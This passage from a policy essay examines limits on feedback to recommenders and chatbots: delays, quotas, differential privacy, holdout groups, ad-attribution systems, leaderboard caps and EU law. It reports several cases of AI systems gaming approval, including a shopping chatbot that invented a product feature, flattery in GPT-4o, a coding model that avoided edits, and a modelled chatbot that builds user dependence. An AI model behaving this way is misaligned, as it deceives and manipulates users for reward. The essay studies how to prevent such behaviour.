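| Holding a change | A new headline style reaches only a test group for 90 days. | Bundle a harmful change with a popular one | Check that assignment was random and recalculate the results |

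### Delays and fewer updates

Bandit theory suggests that delaying feedback by a week would mostly stop the news app from following readers' passing interests and would barely slow its learning about their lasting weaknesses. Much of the learning blocked by the delay would be useful, but the delay would also prevent some fast harms, such as promoting a false rumour because it is popular this hour.

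A rule that delays feedback would have to cover a model's inputs as well as its training, because recommenders like Yandex Music's can react to a skipped song without retraining. Each message a user sends to a chatbot is partly a response to its last reply, so a strict delay would make conversation impossible. A workable rule would have to allow learning within a conversation and delay only what the system carries over to later ones.

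A cap on updates would hardly affect an app that chooses among a few fixed headlines. Gao and colleagues proved that a few well-spaced updates work nearly as well as continuous ones for this kind of choice. The cap would matter more if a language model rewrote the winning headline after each update. Under the earlier assumptions, 52 weekly rounds of four headlines gain 53.6 × r × σ in a year, while 12 monthly rounds gain 12.4 × r × σ. The app could raise the monthly schedule's gain to 25.9 × r × σ by comparing 40 headlines a month instead of four, if it had enough readers to measure each headline as accurately as before.

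Slower learning may also eventually produce the same result as faster learning. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates chatbots that adapt to the politics of the people who choose them. One setting controls how strongly the chatbots respond to feedback, and another controls how strongly they are pulled back towards a neutral baseline.

A limit on speed is much more useful if something also pulls the system back to neutral. Suppose each update moves a chatbot a fraction a of the way to its users' average view and a fraction b of the way back to neutral. It settles a/(a + b) of the way from neutral to the users' view. Without any pull to neutral (b = 0), chatbots with a = 1% and a = 10% both end up at the users' view, though the slower one takes about ten times as long. With b = 5%, the faster chatbot settles 67% of the way there and the slower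 one 17%.

### Quotas and caps per person

Quotas have to be very low. In the example of 20 headlines, an app that kept only 1,000 of every 100,000 responses still got about a third of the gain. The sample should also be random, because a learner that can choose which responses to read needs far fewer of them.

A strict quota mainly prevents a system from finding small effects and from learning about small groups. If 2% of users are vulnerable, as in one of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a quota of a million reactions would include about 20,000 from them, while a quota of 10,000 would include about 200. But if another 2% of users rely on screen readers, the smaller quota would make it equally hard to learn that a new layout slightly slows them down.

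A cap on feedback per person limits what a system can learn about an individual. Without one, the short-video app in the earlier example could detect within about ten weeks that a viewer finishes 52.5% of videos that make her angry and 50% of the others. With a cap of 1,000 responses a year, the app could reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more. It could still learn her strong tastes, such as a love of jazz, and might also find her pronounced weaknesses.

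The cap would do almost nothing to limit learning about people in general. Ten million viewers with 1,000 responses each would supply ten billion a year, and the app could apply to each viewer what it learned from similar ones. The rule should also cover more than deliberate experiments, because otherwise the app could learn from ordinary viewing records, though less reliably.

### Noise and differential privacy

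Another way to limit feedback is to record responses less exactly. A video app might record only whether someone finished a video, not how many seconds they watched. Adding random noise to responses has an advantage over this kind of rounding, because it can come with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy.

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, defines the guarantee by comparing two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A randomized analysis K satisfies it if, for every set S of possible results,

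P(K(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(K(D′) is in S).

A smaller ε sets a stricter limit. One person's data can make any result at most 11% more likely at ε = 0.1, and at most 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1.

The news app could add noise to each headline's total clicks, or each reader's phone could add noise to its own report. In the second case, with ε = 1, a phone would have a 73% chance of reporting truthfully whether its owner clicked and a 27% chance of reporting the opposite. Because these rates are known, the app can still estimate how many people clicked. The table shows how the noise affects the winner's average true lead, in percentage points, in the example of 20 headlines. It treats each response as coming from a different person.

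| People per headline | No noise | Noise in the totals | Noise in each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Adding noise to the totals makes almost no difference, because it typically changes a headline's count by only a click or two. Adding noise to each response has the same effect as making the audience about 20 times smaller.

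*Differentially Private Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Hanna, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar contrast for bandit algorithms. Ignoring logarithms and constants, regret after T choices is about √T + 1/ε if a trusted server adds the noise, and √T/ε if each person's device does. For 100 million choices and ε = 0.1, these come to 10,010 and 100,000. The paper also shows that a trusted intermediary who shuffles the responses can bring regret back down to about √T + 1/ε, which is good for privacy but makes noise a weaker limit on learning.

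Differential privacy is meant to let analysts learn about people in general. Dwork illustrates this with Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. They would have risen even if she had not taken part, so the harm came from the finding rather than her participation. An app could likewise satisfy a strict privacy guarantee, discover that flattery works on most people, and flatter someone who had never supplied any data.

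The guarantee is more useful against learning about one person, but only if it covers all of that person's responses together, because, as Dwork notes, privacy loss accumulates. If a reader's phone sends 100 reports a day at ε = 1 each, the simplest bound for the whole day is ε = 100, which offers effectively no protection. If the limit is instead a total of ε = 1 for a month in which she makes 3,000 responses, one report at ε = 1 would provide far more information than dividing that total among all 3,000, so a strict privacy budget in effect limits how many reports her phone sends.

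An auditor could start with Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), published by the American standards agency NIST. In a presentation on the guidelines, NIST warns that noise affects small groups more and can create or amplify bias. Like a quota, the noise would hide both a small group's weaknesses and its needs.

### Holding a change until slow outcomes arrive

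If the app had to hold each change for 90 days and reject any that reduced retention, it could catch the alarming headlines from the earlier example with 107,000 readers per style. It would also complete only about four rounds of rewriting a year.

Smaller harms could still go undetected. Detecting a drop in retention of 0.1 points instead of 0.6 would require about 3.9 million readers per style, and an app's developers might release dozens of changes that each do this much harm without noticing any. A holdout group like Facebook's would reveal their combined effect.

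The Model Bill uses a group of this kind. Each year, platforms would have to publish results for the group and for everyone else, and pay for an independent audit. The bill measures success by what users say they want, such as in surveys and settings, and excludes engagement data such as clicks and watch time. But platforms would still choose the exact metrics, and most users would get each change immediately, so the bill would expose slow harms without preventing them. It also covers changes to a recommender's "design", which may not include automatic retraining every ten minutes. State officials could settle this in the rules they would write under the bill.

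Simulating outcomes might shorten the wait for feedback based on them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot. One learned from ratings given straight after a conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation had shown whether the chosen product met the customer's needs. A language model played the customers and gave the ratings during training. The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people, who rated the chatbot out of five before and after learning whether the product suited them.

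| Training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Share who regretted their decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Immediate ratings rewarded the chatbot for raising customers' hopes, and in one example it invented a feature that the televisions on offer lacked. It had less to gain from raising hopes when the simulated outcome was based on the product's true features. The method suits shopping because those features largely determine whether the customer will be satisfied. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, more complicated chains of events would need more elaborate simulations. For example, nobody can reliably simulate how a year with a companion chatbot affects someone.

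The chatbot did better because of what its ratings judged. Its feedback was no slower or scarcer, because the simulation supplied each outcome during training.

### Limits compared with a better objective

Delays, update caps, quotas, caps per person and noise all reduce both useful and harmful learning. They reduce harmful learning more only where the harm depends on something they restrict, such as detailed knowledge of one person. Holding a change is different because it adds a measurement of what the change did to people, and the decision about the change depends on that measurement. This makes it partly a change of objective.

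Regulators could still apply limits selectively. *A model of behavioral manipulation* (2023) studies products whose "glossiness" makes them look better than they are. If glossiness lasts a long time, a platform that knows more than its users makes them worse off by steering them towards glossy products. Offering more products makes the manipulation worse. This suggests, though the model does not test it, that limits matter more where people discover their mistakes slowly, as with investments or companionship, than for jokes or recipes.

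Changing the objective is usually more direct than limiting feedback. A quota on hearts from Meta AI's users would have made the reward model less accurate, but the model would still have rewarded goodbyes. Giving hearts no weight removed that reward.

A better objective is harder to specify and check. Kanwal and Tran would limit both the total preference change over a period and the change at each step. Both limits would apply to the difference between the person's preferences and what they would have been under a baseline, which for an educational system might be a human tutor. But a company would have to estimate preferences it can't observe, and Kanwal and Tran leave open which baseline to use and how large the total budget should be. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty for preference shifts will penalize some harmless systems, because nobody can list every safe change.

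The best argument for limiting feedback is that an auditor can count responses and updates without deciding what is good for people. The limits would then serve as a backup in case the objective is wrong.

### Reading responses for monitoring but not for training

Limiting feedback can also delay repairs. If OpenAI had been unable to read any responses for a month, GPT-4o's flattery would probably have lasted much longer than a few days.

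A rule could let a company read responses immediately for monitoring while keeping them out of training. Monitoring staff would see complaints, failures and safety measurements in full. They could withdraw a version or restore the previous one, but they couldn't use the data to choose among new versions. An auditor could check who had access to the data, and retrain a small model from the records permitted for training to confirm that the company's process works without the withheld responses.

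Some information would still get through. A weekly decision to keep or withdraw a version conveys at most 52 bits a year, far less than a click log. A company could exploit even this by releasing many versions and keeping whichever survived.

Repairs that improve the system are a harder case. When Cursor's engineers changed Composer's reward to stop it avoiding edits, they fixed a fault, but they also used data from live use to decide how to train the model. The Model Bill offers a possible test for such cases, since it would let officials exempt a change that reduces direct and immediate harm without increasing engagement or revenue. A repair that also increased either would have to go through the full process.

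### Stored data and large audiences

A company that can't collect new responses may use old ones, as Meta did to train its advertising model. A rule could count stored responses towards the quota or require companies to delete them after a year. Neither measure could remove what a language model has learned about persuasion from books and websites.

Reliance on stored data could even make a system worse. In the earlier example of a flawed reward model, detecting a bad headline took about 30,000 live readers per headline, so an app with a quota of 1,000 would probably miss it. Unrestricted monitoring would solve this if the app could use live responses to reject bad headlines but not to choose the best one.

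Some limits would also favour companies with large audiences. Adding noise to each response reduces the winning headline's lead from 0.47 to 0.43 points for an app with a million readers per headline, and from 0.35 to 0.11 for one with 10,000. The lead at the larger app grows from about 1.3 times the lead at the smaller one to nearly four times. A quota that lets every company read the same percentage of responses would also leave the largest companies with the most data. A fixed quota of 10,000 responses per headline would reduce the larger app's lead to 0.35 and leave the smaller app's unchanged at 0.35.

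### Slow outcomes and the incentive to change people

A system rewarded only for slow outcomes may have a stronger incentive to change the people who produce them. Oberman works through the case of a chatbot rewarded for its users' approval. In each round, the chatbot can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that makes the user more dependent on it. Dependent users question its answers less and approve of them more, so building dependence lowers approval now but raises it later.

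In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds dependence lowers approval by 0.1 units. It also closes 1% of the remaining gap to complete reliance, which adds at most 0.01 units in every later round. The chatbot values each round 5% less than the one before. If the user doesn't rely on the chatbot at the start, it needs 15 later rounds to make up for the approval lost by the first such message. Building dependence therefore never produces a net gain if the relationship resets after 15 rounds, but it can if the reset comes after 16.

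Capping how much of the advice a person follows limits how much control they can lose from then on, but the chatbot may still gain by building dependence up to the cap. Neither a cap nor a reset undoes harm that has already happened, and both sacrifice useful help. In the model, a reset also returns the user's reliance to a fixed level, but deleting a real chatbot's memory would not remove the user's habit of trusting it.

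Short horizons don't prevent harmful influence either. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a recommender that never recommends harmful content but can make users more likely to consume it. In this model, maximizing clicks alone can shift users' preferences towards harmful content.

A company could reduce the incentive by using slow outcomes only to reject changes. For example, it could discard any headline style that lowers 90-day retention but give no credit to a style that raises it. A style that made readers dependent on the app would then get no credit for the extra months they stayed. A harmful style that raises both clicks and retention would still pass, so the company would also need to ask readers, including those who had left, whether the app had been good for them.

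## Existing limits on feedback and their measured effects

Apple and Google have both restricted what advertisers can learn after showing an ad, in order to protect privacy. Researchers have measured how ads have performed since the restrictions began, and these measurements are the best available evidence on how limiting feedback affects a system that tries to influence people.

### Apple's delayed and coarsened reports

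Since 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency rule has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The SKAdNetwork system and its successor, AdAttributionKit, still let an advertiser learn which ads lead people to install its app. The phone matches the ad to the installation and sends the advertising network a report, known as a postback, that doesn't identify the person.

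According to Apple's *Receiving ad attributions and postbacks*, a phone can send up to three postbacks for the winning ad. AdExchanger gives the period each one covers, and a developer guide on skills.sh gives the delays.

| Period after installation | When the postback arrives | Most detail about the person's actions |
|---|---|---|
| First two days | 24–48 hours after the period ends | One of 64 values |
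| Days 3–7 | 24–144 hours after the period ends | A coarse value: low, medium or high |
| Days 8–35 | 24–144 hours after the period ends | A coarse value: low, medium or high |

Suppose someone installs a game, buys coins the next day and subscribes on day 10. Unless the app closes a period early, the ad network learns of the coin purchase two to three days after it happens and of the subscription 26 to 31 days after it starts. An advertiser that rewrites its ads after each postback could complete about 100 rounds a year using early purchases, but only nine or ten using subscriptions.

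The detail also depends on the size of the crowd. Apple's *Using AdAttributionKit to measure app ad performance* explains that the company sends less data when there are fewer conversions (installations, purchases or other actions the advertiser wants), so that nobody can match a postback to a person. Linkrunner's *What is Crowd Anonymity?* lists four tiers. In the lowest, the network gets a two-digit campaign label and no information about what the person did after installing. In the highest, it gets a four-digit label, the detailed value and the name of the app that showed the ad. PPC Land reports that Apple has since added the person's country, but only for even larger crowds.

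The labels also limit how many ads an advertiser can compare, since a two-digit label can distinguish only 100 ads and a four-digit label 10,000. By the best-of-k formula, the best of 10,000 ads would have a lead about 54% larger than the best of 100, if the advertiser could measure them all perfectly.

This design has a serious flaw as a model for making influence safer. It delays and blurs slow outcomes more than fast ones, which gives advertisers a reason to optimize for what people do in their first two days. It also doesn't delay or blur clicks, which the network sees as soon as they happen.

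### Losing targeting data and losing outcome data

Apple's tracking rule took away two kinds of data at once. Targeting data, such as which shops a person visited last week, describe the person before the ad appears. Outcome data describe what the person did after seeing the ad, and only these are feedback on the ad.

*Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025) measured the combined effect, using data from a 2024 working-paper sample of over 4,200 online retailers. It compared Meta ads optimized for purchases, which rely heavily on data from other companies' sites, with ads from the same advertisers optimized for clicks, which rely on that data less. After Apple's rule took effect, click rates on the purchase-optimized ads fell by 37% relative to the click-optimized ads. Firms that had depended more on Meta lost 8% to 40% of their revenue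 relative to less exposed firms, and smaller firms bore most of the loss.

These figures can't show how much of the damage came from lost feedback. Meta could no longer see many of the purchases its ads led to, but it also knew less about who might be interested in an ad before showing it.

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of outcome data. According to a 2023 presentation, the study covered more than 70,000 advertisers whose Meta ads were optimized for purchases. For a small share of each advertiser's traffic, Meta chose whom to show the ad by predicted clicks instead of predicted purchases, using the same information about each person. The researchers also withheld the ads from some people at random to measure how many purchases the ads caused.

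Wernerfelt and colleagues report that the median cost of gaining one extra customer rose 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93, when clicks were the signal. The same budget therefore gained about 24% fewer customers, and small advertisers again lost the most.

This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how outcome feedback affects a deployed system's influence on people. A system that lost feedback on its target outcome but kept a fast proxy still had about three quarters of its effect. A limit that removed data on purchases but not on clicks would therefore weaken an advertising system only moderately, and would push it towards optimizing for clicks, the more superficial signal.

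The 2023 presentation, which put the rise in cost at 35%, also reported a six-month follow-up, in which the cost of gaining a long-term customer rose by only 16%. Some of the extra customers found with the purchase data may therefore have bought once and never returned. The experiment can't show whether people were better off with either kind of ad. It also changed only a small share of traffic, so advertisers and Meta had little reason to adapt, as they would if everyone lost the data. One of the four researchers worked at Meta.

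### Google's system and its withdrawal

Google planned a similar limit for its Chrome browser. It was part of the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools meant to replace third-party cookies, the small files that let companies follow people between websites. Its Attribution Reporting API handled feedback (Google, 2024). The browser matched an ad to a later conversion, such as a purchase, and could report it either as a single event, with some delay and noise, or in an encrypted report that a separate service combined with others to produce totals. Each view or click could yield at most 20 reported conversions.

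Google measured the same ads with the new system and with existing methods, which isolates the errors in the outcome data. *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025), by Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, summarizes the results. The new system's count was wrong by more than 20% for 15% of campaigns on Google Search and 25% on YouTube. On two Google products that handle ads elsewhere on the web, errors were that large for more than two thirds of campaigns when the system counted purchases after a click, and for over 95% when it counted purchases after people had only seen the ad. The CMA estimates that the measurement errors would have cost Search up to 10% of its revenue and YouTube 10% to 20%.

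Even with such errors, an advertiser could still find its best ad if the browser missed the same share of purchases for every ad.

Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi (2025) tested the full Privacy Sandbox on over 200 million ad impressions. Removing third-party cookies reduced publishers' revenue by 29.1%, and the Sandbox recovered only 4.2% of that loss.

| Study | Targeting data | Outcome data | Result |
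|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues | Reduced | Reduced | Click rate 37% lower than for less affected ads |
| Wernerfelt and colleagues | Unchanged | Clicks replaced purchases | Cost per extra customer up 31% |
| CMA, on measurement errors at YouTube | Not part of the estimate | Delayed, noisy and capped | Revenue down 10–20% |
| Gu and colleagues | Reduced | Reduced | Publishers' revenue down 29% without cookies |

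The results use different measures, so the rows don't show how much of the total loss came from each kind of data. But the second and third rows show that losing outcome data has a substantial effect by itself.

Google never made advertisers depend on the Attribution Reporting API. In April 2025 it decided to keep its existing approach to third-party cookies. That October, Chavez (2025) announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that the company would retire the API because of low adoption and doubts about its value. In *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, Lin (2025) proposed removing it from Chrome 150, which Google scheduled for July 2026. About 20% of page loads still used the API, but Lin expected use to fall because cookies could do the same job.

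Companies had little reason to use delayed, noisy reports when exact ones were available. A voluntary limit on user feedback would face the same problem, as would a compulsory limit that left some channels open.

Apple's and Google's systems also restrict only what a company learns about people's behaviour on other companies' apps and sites, whereas a recommender or chatbot gets nearly all of its feedback inside its own app. The two systems show that software can delay, blur and cap feedback for very many people, and that this weakens optimization. They provide little evidence about what would happen if a video app received data on when people stopped watching a week late.

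### Submission caps and the Ladder

Machine-learning competitions limit feedback to keep their scores reliable. Entrants submit predictions, and a leaderboard shows how well these match a hidden set of answers. An entrant who sees enough scores can use them to adjust predictions to match the hidden answers without getting better at the task.

Suppose the hidden test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and an entrant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. Each set scores close to 50%, with a standard error of half a point. The entrant reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that all 1,000 sets are now slightly better than chance, and then takes a majority vote on each question. With k submissions and n questions, the combined entry scores about

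½ + 0.32 × √(k/n),

which is 60% here. On new questions it would still score 50%. Simply picking the best of the 1,000 sets would have scored only 51.6%, so most of the gain comes from combining many weak pieces of feedback.

A daily cap reduces k, the number of submissions. Five a day for 90 days would allow 450 submissions, still enough to score about 57%. Because the gain grows with the square root of k, limiting it to one percentage point would require a cap of about ten submissions for the whole competition. Moderate quotas on people's responses have the same weakness.

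*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed limiting what each submission reveals. The method rounds scores and shows a new one only if an entry beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin; otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of two points, hardly any of the 1,000 random sets would produce a new score, so the majority vote would have almost no information to use. Blum and Hardt proved that the method keeps the leaderboard accurate even when entrants adapt to their earlier scores, and it worked well on real submissions to a competition on the website Kaggle.

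Entrants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when someone holds M accounts, a test needs about M/ε³ questions to keep the error within ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, so ten accounts would require ten times as many questions as one. Extra identities would weaken a cap on feedback per person in the same way.

A company could apply the Ladder to A/B tests by telling its product teams a result only when a variant beats the current version by a clear margin. But the Ladder protects against learning chance patterns in one fixed test, whereas the worrying effects of learning from people are real, and large ones would easily exceed the margin. If most users rated flattery much higher than plain answers, the teams would still learn of it. The method would hide small effects and many false winners, so it might even make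 optimization more reliable.

### Unequal access to human votes

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where people ask a question, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. It is more relevant to influence than a Kaggle competition is, because its scores come from people's reactions. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than how well a model does on long, consequential tasks.

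*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the Arena gave some companies far more feedback than others. Some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. If ten versions were equally good, luck alone would make the best measured score 1.5 standard errors too high on average. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the Arena's data, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit laboratories.

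The researchers also tested how much this data helped by training models on a fixed budget with varying proportions of Arena examples. A moderate proportion raised performance on ArenaHard, an automated test built from similar questions, by an estimated 112% relative to training without them. It did little for other tasks, because the models had mostly learned to do well with one audience's questions and tastes.

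This result applies fairly well to other systems that learn from people's approval, but the 112% gain was on ArenaHard, which an automated judge scored, not human voters. The unequal shares show that sampling may not follow a quota's rules in practice. The Arena had published rules on how often it sampled each model, but its sampling didn't match them, and outsiders discovered this only by analysing the data.

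### Notifications in batches

Some limits apply on the user's side. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Nicholas Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to receive their phone notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. Those who received batches three times a day reported better moods, more attention and more control over their phones than those who received notifications as usual. People who got no notifications had few of these benefits and were more anxious about missing something.

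Batching notifications delays feedback, because people can't respond to a message until it arrives. But it also interrupts people less often, which probably explains their better moods. The apps were still learning from all their other users, so delayed responses from a few hundred people would hardly have changed what the apps sent.

Sending fewer notifications also reduces the volume of feedback. *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications on Usage* describes a trial in which 77 people used a stress-management app. Those who got daily notifications viewed and acted on more of them than those who got occasional ones, but viewed about the same percentage.

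To test a feedback limit on its own, researchers would have to deliver every message on time and delay only the app's record of the responses. They would also have to give the affected users a separate copy of the model that couldn't learn from anyone else.

### What the law restricts

American rules on research with human subjects didn't require Facebook to get consent for its study of emotional posts, because it was a private company running its own experiment. The DETOUR Act, proposed in 2019, would have barred online services with more than 100 million monthly users from dividing people into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without their informed consent. It would also have required an independent board to review the experiments. Senators introduced new versions in 2021 and 2023, but none of the three became law.

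The DETOUR Act came closest of these laws and proposals to restricting feedback itself, because its consent rule would have left companies with far fewer people to test on. But it might not have covered a recommender that learned from ordinary viewing records without assigning anyone to a test group.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already bans online platforms from using deceptive or manipulative interfaces, and it requires the largest ones to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. If people choose that feed, the platform can't use their past responses to select what they see, but it can still record their new responses and train on them. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a preliminary finding that the European Commission made against a short-video platform under the Act in February 2026. The Commission objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications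 and highly personalized recommendations.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed another law, the Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the law would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every business with an online interface and let the Commission impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force.

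The proposal also deals with "addictive design". Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the recent KIDS Act proposal are the first to use the term in the operative text of EU legislation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal would let users turn such features off. According to the Chinese report, the draft covered autoplay, rewards for daily streaks, notifications unrelated to a user's own activity, and chatbots that simulate a relationship to keep people talking.

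Critics disagree about whether this goes too far. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) says the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that its definition could apply equally to an engrossing book. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users.

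An off switch limits feedback only indirectly. A viewer who turns off autoplay will probably watch fewer videos and so give the app fewer responses. But she will have to choose each video, and the app may learn more about what she wants from a deliberate choice than from a video that started by itself.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A similar clause in a feedback limit could stop a company from replacing a delayed signal with a faster one that predicts it.

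As these accounts describe them, neither European law restricts how soon or how often a system may learn, or from how many responses. The proposal does restrict some uses of what a system has learned about an individual. For example, advertisers could not use profiling to target someone they know with reasonable certainty to be a minor. But they could still train a model on millions of adults' responses and show the minor whichever ad works best on average.
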